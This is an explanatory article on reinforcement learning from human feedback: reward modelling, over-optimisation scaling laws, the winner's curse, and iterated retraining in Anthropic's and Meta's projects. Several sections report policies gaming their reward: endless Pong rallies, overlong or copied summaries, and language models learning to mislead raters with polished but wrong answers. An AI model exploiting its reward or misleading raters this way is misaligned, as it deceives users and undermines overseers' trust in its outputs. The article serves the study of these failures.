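# Retraining reward models on a policy's own outputs, and the risk that polished errors fool the raters

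## Background: learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on tasks where people can recognise a good answer but cannot write a rule to score it. People called raters compare two or more answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any answer. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The language model being trained is called the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and here the actions are answers to a prompt.

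The method started with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies for these tasks without giving them the tasks' own scores. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. The reward model learned from their picks while the policy trained against it. About an hour of feedback was enough for a simulated robot to learn a backflip, for which nobody had a good hand-written reward. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to text, using a version of GPT-2 to continue stories in a set style and to summarise articles. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to summarise Reddit posts with models of up to 6.7 billion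 parameters.

RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is now one of several training stages. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* discusses it alongside supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written examples, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. RLHF is mostly used for style, tone and other preferences that are hard to quantify.

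### One prompt, two answers

The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the outputs of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

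The Ramaphosa answer was also correct, since Zuma left office in 2018. But the record of the comparison contains only the prompt, the two answers and the choice, not the rater's reason. The Ramaphosa answer is longer, is a full sentence and includes a polite caution, and any of these could have swayed the rater as easily as the correct name. Separating these explanations requires many comparisons, including some in which the features conflict, such as a long wrong answer against a short correct one.

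PRISM's two answers came from different models, but in training, developers usually sample both from the policy being trained. For the first batch of comparisons, the policy is the starting model, a pretrained language model already fine-tuned on written examples of good answers.

Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, which is one reason to ask raters to compare answers instead. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) also argue in *RLHF Deciphered* that ranking produces more data, since ranking four answers gives six pairs, while scoring them gives four data points.

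### From choices to scores

The reward model is itself a language model. Developers commonly copy the starting model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for answer y to prompt x. This number scores the whole answer, so a false sentence in an otherwise helpful reply gets no score of its own. The error can only lower the overall score, and only if the reward model detects it.

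To connect scores with choices, developers need an assumption about how the one produces the other. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

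Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 2 and the Zuma answer a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that about 73% of raters would choose the Ramaphosa answer. The prediction would be 50% if the scores were equal, 88% for a difference of 2, and 95% for a difference of 3.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. For a pair in which the rater preferred answer W (the winner) to answer L (the loser), the cross-entropy loss is

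loss = −log σ(r(x, W) − r(x, L)),

and training lowers the average of this quantity over all the pairs. With the scores above, a rater who picks the Ramaphosa answer produces a loss of 0.31. A rater who picks the Zuma answer produces a loss of 1.31 and pushes the two scores towards each other much harder. If 100 raters compare this one pair and 73 of them choose the Ramaphosa answer, the average loss is lowest when the difference in scores equals log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1. The fitted difference is a vote share in another notation. Raters who went by the facts and raters who went by the length of the answer count equally towards it.

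A single score has no meaning by itself, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. It also doesn't change the policy that training would ideally produce, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Developers therefore set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, set it so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

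The plain formula also implies that raters almost never choose the worse of two answers when one is much better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, since people make mistakes at some constant rate however easy the question is. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater picks at random, with both answers equally likely, which caps the predicted probability of choosing either answer at 95%.

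### From scores to a new policy

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step is to change the policy so that its answers get the highest possible average score. Developers do not quite do that. The reward model learned from answers of a certain kind, and its scores are trustworthy only near them, while optimisation moves the policy towards answers of another kind, a problem that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) describe in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. So the objective includes a charge for moving away:

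maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y on prompt x, and π_ref is the same for a reference model, usually the starting model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers that the policy produces. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

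This problem has an exact solution, for which Rafailov and colleagues give a full derivation. Define a candidate policy by

π_new(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for r(x, y) gives an expression for the score in terms of π_new. Substituting it into the objective turns the objective, for each prompt, into

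β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π_new).

The term with Z(x) does not depend on the policy, so the ideal policy is the one that minimizes the divergence. The minimum is zero, reached only when π equals π_new. Under the ideal policy, each answer's probability is therefore its old probability multiplied by exp(score/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

The result depends heavily on β. Suppose the starting model gives the bare Zuma answer four times as often as the Ramaphosa answer, and the reward model scores the Ramaphosa answer 1 point higher. With β = 1, the odds shift by a factor of e, about 2.7, in favor of the Ramaphosa answer, but the Zuma answer remains more likely. With β = 0.1, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the ideal policy gives the Ramaphosa answer about 5,500 times as often as the Zuma answer. In practice, Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for summaries of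 news articles, with scores scaled so that 1 point was one standard deviation among the original model's outputs.

The same exponential applies to mistaken scores. If the reward model overrates an answer by half a point, at β = 0.1 the ideal policy makes that answer about 150 times more likely, relative to other answers, than it would with an accurate score. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, whatever its score. The next section covers over-optimisation, which concerns how far a policy can be optimised against a reward model before true quality stops rising.

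Nobody can compute the ideal policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Developers instead approximate it by sampling. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm, repeatedly draws answers from the policy, makes those that score better than expected more probable and the others less so, and limits the size of each step. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Neither method necessarily produces the ideal policy. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues found that their PPO policies fell well short of the ideal after two million samples, and that longer training closed most of the gap.

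### Three standards and two gaps

An answer can be judged by three standards. True quality is what the developers want, such as that the named person really is president or that the program works. The raters' judgement is which answer people choose when shown the options, and it is only evidence of which is better. The reward model's score, which drives the training, is a prediction of that judgement.

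*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three reward functions. Establishing the true reward typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. The human reward comes from individuals under time pressure, who rely on shortcuts and overlook subtle errors. The training reward is an automatic stand-in derived from the human reward, and it inherits the weaknesses of those human judgements.

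An invented third answer to the South African question shows how the standards can conflict. Suppose the policy writes two confident, polished sentences stating that Jacob Zuma is president and giving the date he took office. Raters know this is wrong and would reject the answer, but the reward model scores it highly because full sentences with dates usually won in the comparisons it learned from. The error is that the reward model's score doesn't match the raters' judgment, and the usual remedy is to show raters more answers of this kind and fit the reward model again.

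Suppose the raters don't know who the president is, don't look it up, and prefer the two polished sentences to a bare "Cyril Ramaphosa". A reward model that predicts their choice is working as intended, and its loss is lower the more confidently it scores the wrong answer above the right one. The error comes from the raters' mistaken preference, so more comparisons by the same raters would reinforce it.

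Much of the theory of RLHF does not model the difference between raters' judgments and the truth. Rafailov and colleagues follow common practice in assuming that a hidden reward function generates the raters' choices through the Bradley–Terry formula, and they aim to recover that function. Chaudhari and colleagues call it the "oracular reward", define it as what governs the raters' feedback, and note that RLHF relies on the feedback to reveal it accurately. Under that definition, a mistake that nearly all raters share is part of the reward to be recovered. Christiano and colleagues allow for raters sometimes choosing as if by coin flip, but this does not correct a shared mistake, which, unlike random errors, does not cancel out over many comparisons.

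The two gaps also differ in how easily developers can measure them. They can measure the gap between the reward model and the raters by collecting fresh comparisons and counting how often the reward model predicts them. Measuring the gap between the raters and the truth requires some standard other than the raters, as Ziegler and colleagues found in 2019. Their raters preferred the policy's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written ones 96% of the time, but inspection showed that the policy had mostly learned to copy whole sentences from the posts. The researchers attributed this to a "mismatch" between the quality they wanted and what the raters evaluated, because copied sentences are quick to check and usually accurate, so raters in a hurry had reason to favour them. As they warned, approval from the same pool of raters showed only that the training had fitted those raters' judgements.

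Stiennon and colleagues responded by defining the task as producing summaries that they themselves judged to be good, then instructing their raters closely and monitoring them against that standard. The raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). The researchers' judgement is a reasonable substitute for the truth when the posts are short enough to read in a minute, but not when an answer contains an error that the researchers would also miss.

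## Why a reward model trained once becomes unreliable

A reward model fitted to the starting model's answers can predict raters' choices between those answers well. It can still push later training in the wrong direction, because training changes the answers it has to score.

### How the search finds overrated answers

At the first step of a run, the policy is the starting model, so its answers resemble the ones raters compared, and the reward model's scores are about as accurate as they will ever be. Each update makes higher-scoring answers more probable, so the next batch contains more of whatever the reward model scores highly, perhaps longer or more confident answers. After enough updates, the policy writes answers that the starting model would almost never have produced. This change is called distribution shift, and Wolf and colleagues consider it a major weakness of collecting comparisons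 only once. The reward model still scores the new answers, even though they no longer resemble the ones raters compared.

A reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers don't cancel out, because training favours answers with high scores. Each score can be treated as the answer's quality plus an error, where quality means, for now, what raters would conclude if they saw the answer. An answer can score highest because it is good or because it is overrated, and usually it is some of both. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it can arise even when the model is highly accurate on its training data.

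*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect when a system measures several candidates and keeps the one that looks best. On fresh measurements, the winner's measured value exceeds its true value on average by

(1 − h²) × σ × κ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the measured values, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the reward model's error, independent of quality, has a standard deviation of 0.5. Then h² is 0.8 and σ is about 1.12. The best-scoring of 100 answers has an average score of 2.8 and an average quality of 2.2. Among 10,000 answers the figures are 4.3 and 3.4. The harder search widens the gap from about 0.6 to 0.9, but it also finds better answers.

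Random error by itself makes scores too optimistic but doesn't make quality fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that when quality and error are normally distributed, an answer's expected quality rises linearly with its score. Quality falls only if the errors grow as the policy's answers become less like those the reward model was trained on. The paper gives the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. The paper reports that optimised policies had written very long answers where a short one was preferable.

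This is hard to detect from accuracy on the original data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model for choosing treatments is accurate and calibrated on historical data from randomly assigned treatments, yet the treatment it rates highest achieves nothing. The model is wrong only where there is very little data, so its average error is small, but the search for the best treatment selects one from that region.

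### Endless rallies and worsening summaries

Christiano and colleagues saw the problem in 2017, when they removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one variant they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, so the reward model never learned from the policy's later behaviour. They reported that this variant performed poorly on simulated robots, with 700 labels per task, and on Atari games, with about 5,500.

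The researchers describe the agents' behaviour in only one task, the table-tennis game Pong. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. The researchers attribute this to a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward, because the situations the agent encountered changed as it learned. An untrained player misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so the reward model probably learned more from early clips about losing points than about winning them. In these tests a program supplied the labels from the game's real score, so labelling errors did not cause the problem.

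Stiennon and colleagues used human raters to measure over-optimisation, in which further gains in reward-model score bring no gain in quality, or a loss. They trained a series of summarisation policies against an earlier version of their reward model, weakening the KL penalty to optimise more strongly. Raters then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, the raters' approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually it declined as the predicted approval rose.

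Stiennon and colleagues' tests of later reward models suggest one way a reward model can start to become unreliable. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an improvement also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model overrated length, and the trained policies did write longer summaries. The researchers also tested ROUGE, an older automatic measure that counts word overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE matched raters' preferences in about 57% of comparisons between the starting model's summaries, but in only about 50% of comparisons between the RLHF policy's summaries, which is no better than chance.

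### Measuring the peak in simulation

Measuring such curves precisely takes more human comparisons than most projects can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. Given a pair of answers from the policy, the gold model always preferred the one it scored higher. They collected 100,000 such comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and used the rest to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

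They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n sampling the divergence follows from n alone: it is log n − (n − 1)/n, with natural logarithms, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. Two formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d).

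R is the average gold score, shifted so that the starting policy scores 0 and scaled so that gold scores have a variance of 1. The coefficient α sets how quickly optimisation raises R at first, and β sets how quickly this gain shrinks. This β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which was zero in most of these runs. Both coefficients depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

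Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, values invented for illustration. The gold score peaks where the curve's slope, α − 2βd, is zero. This happens at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, a divergence of 6.25, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gold score there is α²/(4β) = 1.25. At n = 60,000 it falls to about 1.16, even though the proxy score of the chosen answers is higher than before. Halving β would double both the value of d at the peak and the peak gold score.

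For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the peak's height is β times that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, again invented values, the score peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is about 20, and falls back to the starting policy's level at about 148. Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in score, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

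Larger proxy reward models had consistently smaller β, so their policies could go further before declining and reached higher peaks. More data also helped, but only above roughly 2,000 comparisons; below that, the proxies barely beat chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved results substantially, while repeating the same comparisons four times did not help.

At a given divergence, the KL penalty in these experiments raised the attainable proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was much like stopping the run early, although the researchers cautioned that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

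One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy reward model of 12 million parameters, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 answers was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Scores on individual questions are erratic, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

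### Later tests

Some newer methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the link between scores and probabilities from the previous section in reverse. It treats β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) as an answer's score, where β is again the strength of the KL penalty, and adjusts the policy until these implied scores fit the raters' choices. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on Reddit summaries with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. GPT-4 judged the results against the dataset's own summaries.

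All three methods over-optimised, with win rates rising and then falling as the allowed divergence grew. Runs with the loosest limits often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model's win rate fell almost immediately, while the largest model was less prone to over-optimisation, particularly with IPO. The reinforcement-learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the data are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than they are for either equation.

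The cause differs somewhat from the one in ordinary RLHF, since these methods do not query a reward model on new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose raters compare answers A and B twice, choose each once, and never see answer C. The DPO loss depends only on how probable A and B are relative to each other, so a policy that gives each of them half the probability minimises it, and so does one that puts all its probability on C. In a small artificial task, they found that all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data.

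They also found that, for DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implied scores in predicting preferences had little or no correlation with the quality of the resulting policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes that other researchers have drawn the same distinction between accuracy and policy quality for separate reward models. A developer who checks a reward model only on a fixed test set may not learn how it will behave when a policy is optimised against it.

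*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how far a larger batch of initial comparisons can postpone the problem, using a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The proxies were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, all between answers from one fixed starting policy. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million multiplies √(log M) by only about 1.4. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse.

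Aouad and colleagues' theoretical model suggests why returns from more comparisons are so slow. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and carry no information about any others, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution rises only as about √(2 log N). The KL divergence a developer allows should therefore grow with log M, and allowing more risks over-optimisation. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers, leaving human labels, actual policy training and comparisons collected as the policy changes to future work.

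The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the general pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. The effect of the policy's own size is less certain. Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but peaked at nearly the same divergence. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this finding rests on two sizes, and that other work has found that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more, earning a higher score but a lower true reward. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

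### Labels that are correct by construction

In these simulations the gold reward model both supplies the labels and judges the outcome, so it cannot be wrong. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the trend remained, but the noise was random, unlike a mistake that most raters share. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their curves leave out the over-optimisation that results when labellers choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

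The same limit applies to Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents, whose labels came from the game's score. Stiennon and colleagues used human raters, but the same pool of raters made both the training comparisons and the final judgments. If the policy had found errors that those raters overlook, the curve would have kept rising.

The riddle shows how a simulation hides this second gap. The proxy's top-scoring answer out of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes. The gold reward model gave it 0.55, compared with 0.48 for the sponge answer, so the experiment counted the pothole sentence as better.

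## One round of retraining, step by step

When a policy's answers have drifted away from the ones raters compared, developers can have raters compare the new answers and then retrain the reward model. Researchers call the repeated procedure iterated, iterative or online RLHF, and each pass is a round. Much of the public detail comes from two older projects. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version, and *Llama 2* (2023) describes Meta's.

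### The loop as an algorithm

Wolf and colleagues write the procedure as a short algorithm. The steps below describe round k, with prompt selection and evaluation added, where π_0 is the starting model.

1. Choose a set of prompts.
2. Sample two answers to each prompt from the previous round's policy, π_(k−1).
3. Ask raters to choose between the answers. This gives a new dataset, D_k, in which each entry holds a prompt, two answers and a choice.
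4. Merge D_k with the earlier datasets, D_1 to D_(k−1), into one training set.
5. Fit a reward model, r_k, to the training set.
6. Choose the model from which the policy will restart.
7. Optimise that model against r_k. The result is the new policy, π_k.
8. Evaluate π_k, then stop or begin round k + 1.

Most of these steps leave the developer a choice.

Each round uses prompts twice, first to produce answers for raters and again when the policy trains against the new reward model. The two sets of prompts can differ. Bai and colleagues took 137,000 training prompts from their raters' conversations and had a language model write another 369,000.

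The current policy must supply answers in step 2 because the aim is to correct the scores of the answers it now gives. Wolf and colleagues sample only from the latest policy, since the older datasets already cover its predecessors. But two answers from one policy can be nearly identical, and the reward model learns little from comparing them. Optimisation makes this more likely by concentrating the policy's probability on fewer answers. Bai and colleagues therefore have raters compare answers from several snapshots at once, taken from different points in training and different rounds. Meta drew the two answers from different model variants and varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

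*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the theory behind this variety. One answer comes from the best policy the data so far can support, and the other from a policy that differs from it where the reward is most uncertain, without moving too far away in KL divergence. The paper cites a theorem for the case where the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of an answer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about d rounds of d/ε² comparisons each are enough to find a policy within roughly ε of the best one. Like much of the theory of RLHF, the theorem does not account for mistakes that raters share.

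The question that raters answer in step 3 also determines what the reward model can learn. For their harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues asked raters to provoke harmful replies and then choose the *more* harmful of two. Conversations became more harmful as they went on, and the data contained little evidence of what a thoughtful reply to a harmful request looks like. As a result, some early policies recommended therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would not have supplied the missing evidence, and the researchers planned to ask raters to choose the best reply instead.

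Wolf and colleagues consider three ways to merge the data: keep only the latest comparisons, keep all of them, or draw a fixed-size sample from all rounds. In their experiments, each round adds comparisons on 1,000 prompts. With all comparisons kept, the reward model trains on 4,000 in the fourth round and 10,000 across the four rounds, compared with 4,000 across the four rounds under either of the other options. Keeping everything takes more computation but helps prevent the reward model from forgetting what raters said about earlier answers.

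Wolf and colleagues start each new reward model from the same checkpoint, so earlier rounds affect it only through the data. The policy can then train against the latest reward model alone, the average score from all the reward models so far, or the lowest of their scores. With the lowest score, an answer that exploits one reward model still gets a low score if another rates it poorly. Using the average or lowest score requires running all k reward models on every answer, while averaging their parameters into a single model requires running only that one.

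The choice of checkpoint can also affect factual errors. Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. According to *Llama 2*, a mismatch in knowledge could lead the reward model to favour invented facts.

### Where the policy restarts

Bai and colleagues went back to the starting model in every round, which discards the earlier optimisation and means repeating it. Continuing from the last policy takes less compute, but Wolf and colleagues point out two risks. The policy may be unable to unlearn bad behaviour from earlier rounds, and its outputs may vary too little for later rounds to learn much from them. A compromise is to blend the last policy's parameters with those of the model it was trained from in that round.

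Developers must also choose the reference model from which the KL penalty measures distance, and it need not be the model from which the policy restarts. The formula for the ideal policy shows why this matters. If the starting model is the reference in every round, the ideal policy after round k is proportional to

π_0(y | x) × exp(r_k(x, y) / β),

and only the latest reward model counts. If each round takes the previous round's policy as its reference, the factors multiply, and the ideal policy is proportional to

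π_0(y | x) × exp((r_1(x, y) + … + r_k(x, y)) / β).

At β = 0.1, as before, overrating an answer by half a point makes it about 150 times too likely. If only the first reward model makes this mistake, the factor of 150 persists with a moving reference, but with a fixed reference it disappears from the ideal policy once retraining corrects the score. Real training doesn't fully reach the ideal policy, so a policy that continues from the last round can keep some of the earlier bias even after the correction.

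Dong and colleagues combined the two approaches. They continued from the last policy but kept the starting model as the reference, which halved their training time. They saw no loss of performance.

### Anthropic's weekly loop

Bai and colleagues trained assistants with up to 52 billion parameters and called their reward models "preference models". The raters were crowdworkers who chatted with the models about any text-based task and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies.

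The researchers tested whether the reward models' scores were calibrated, meaning that among pairs where a model gives one answer a 73% chance of winning, raters choose that answer 73% of the time. Models trained on the helpfulness data were well calibrated on held-out comparisons, but their accuracy fell when both answers in a pair had high scores. Such pairs were rare in the data, good answers are harder to tell apart, and two high scores tend to be close together. Optimisation pushes the policy towards these high-scoring answers, where the reward model is least accurate.

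In another experiment, the researchers split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, optimised policies against one and scored the results with the other. The two reward models agreed for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting it. This check needs no new labels, but both reward models learned from the same raters, and the paper acknowledges that the check can miss errors the two models share.

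The proposed remedy was to train the best policy possible and use it to collect comparisons. Because the policy was trained to score highly, its answers would supply the missing data at the top of the score range. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, the team mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, then trained new reward models and policies. The team trained the final reward model on three kinds of data.

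| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| RLHF policies from successive rounds | 22,000 | none | 67% |

The last column shows that even after training on the policies' own answers, the reward model predicted raters' choices between those answers less well than it predicted choices between the starting model's answers. Bai and colleagues took this as a sign that the policies' answers had improved and become harder to rank.

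Crowdworkers compared policies by talking to two models at once, and their win rates were converted into Elo scores. A one-point difference in reward-model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly loop to those trained only on the earlier data. However, the weekly policies also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings.

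The team therefore ran a controlled test of two policies with otherwise identical settings. One used a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. The other's reward model was trained on the same total number, with about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy whose reward model was trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters as well as the number of comparisons. However, the test can't separate the effect of fresh answers from that of better labelling, because the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and the researchers expected its quality had probably improved by the time the later data came in.

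The Elo scores did not match the reward model's predictions. As training went on, crowdworkers' preference for the newer snapshots grew, but by much less than the scores implied. Bai and colleagues considered three explanations:

- During training, the policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' tests, the competing models wrote every reply, so the conversations themselves were different.
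- Scores on a single line may exaggerate large differences. If A scores 2 points above B and B scores 2 above C, the formula predicts that A beats C 98% of the time. Raters might prefer A to B and B to C at the predicted 88% and still choose A over C less often than 98%.
- The reward model may overrate the policy's answers, which would be over-optimisation.

They tested these explanations by having the reward model score the crowdworkers' actual conversations. Its predictions moved much closer to the real Elo scores, so the change in conversations explained a significant part of the discrepancy. Counting only which answer the reward model ranked higher, not by how much, made little further difference. A reward model can therefore be up to date on the policy's answers and still mislead developers because the prompts are unlike those of real users.

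All of these measurements compare the reward model with the raters. The paper includes only a few observations about how well the raters' judgments matched the truth. The researchers told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with broken web links. The weekly loop had no step that would correct this preference. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of comparisons.

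The reward models also failed on a few examples that Anthropic's own staff had written. In the worst one, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests a web search. The other reply is a detailed explanation, supposedly from a government website, which gives the total number of electors as 270 (there are 538, and 270 are needed to win). The reward model strongly preferred the detailed reply. Bai and colleagues suggest that the model may have failed because it had seen only model-written answers. But a crowdworker who did not check the figures could easily have made the same choice, in which case showing raters more such answers would not help.

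### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta ran the loop on a much larger scale. Its raters made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, growing from 5,561 in the first to 249,356 in the last. For each comparison, a rater wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and rated how much better the chosen one was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. Over the same period, Meta trained five versions of the chat model by RLHF, collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new version.

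Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, and set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch for testing. It plotted accuracy across batches but published no table of values. Accuracy generally rose as data accumulated, was higher for larger reward models, and had not levelled off by the end. Each batch brought both more comparisons and newer answers, so the plots don't separate the two effects. The controlled test by Bai and colleagues is better evidence of how much each contributes.

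The final helpfulness reward model matched raters' preferences on 63.2% of the helpfulness test pairs. Its accuracy was 80.7% when raters thought one answer was significantly better, but 54.7%, little better than chance, when they saw almost no difference. These near-ties became much more common over time because, as the policy improved, raters more often had two good answers to choose from. Meta had also asked raters to start with simple prompts and move on to harder ones. Comparisons from later rounds were therefore more relevant to the current policy, but each was less informative.

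Up to the fourth version, Meta optimised the policy by rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which means fine-tuning the model on the winners of best-of-n sampling as if they were written examples. For the final version, Meta added PPO afterwards. Up to the third version, the winning answers came only from the version before, and the third version was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Meta then brought back the best answers from all earlier rounds and reported that this fixed the problem, though it gave no figures. Old data can therefore matter for optimising the policy as well as for fitting the reward model.

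To evaluate new versions, Meta picked promising candidates by their scores under its latest reward models, then compared those scores with the scores of a more general reward model trained on public data. A divergence between the two would have suggested over-optimisation. Meta saw none and guessed that retraining had helped to prevent it. It also put the old and new versions side by side in the next batch of comparisons, which tested for regressions without requiring extra data.

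Raters judged the major versions separately from the training loop's automatic checks. On about 4,000 prompts, the largest model beat ChatGPT 36% of the time and tied 31.5% of the time. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, so this test provides little evidence about wrong answers that look right in subjects that have correct answers.

### The same loop without a separate reward model

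DPO merges two steps of the loop, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy, into one calculation. Iterative DPO keeps the other steps. In each round, the current policy writes new answers, a person or an automated system labels them, and developers add the new pairs to the old ones and run DPO again. Ordinary DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, often written by other models.

Dong and colleagues could not afford human labels, so they trained a reward model on public comparisons and used it in place of raters. They split 60,000 prompts into three rounds of 20,000. In each round, an 8-billion-parameter policy wrote several answers to every prompt at two temperatures. The reward model ranked the answers, and the best and worst for each prompt became a new preference pair. The researchers then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO.

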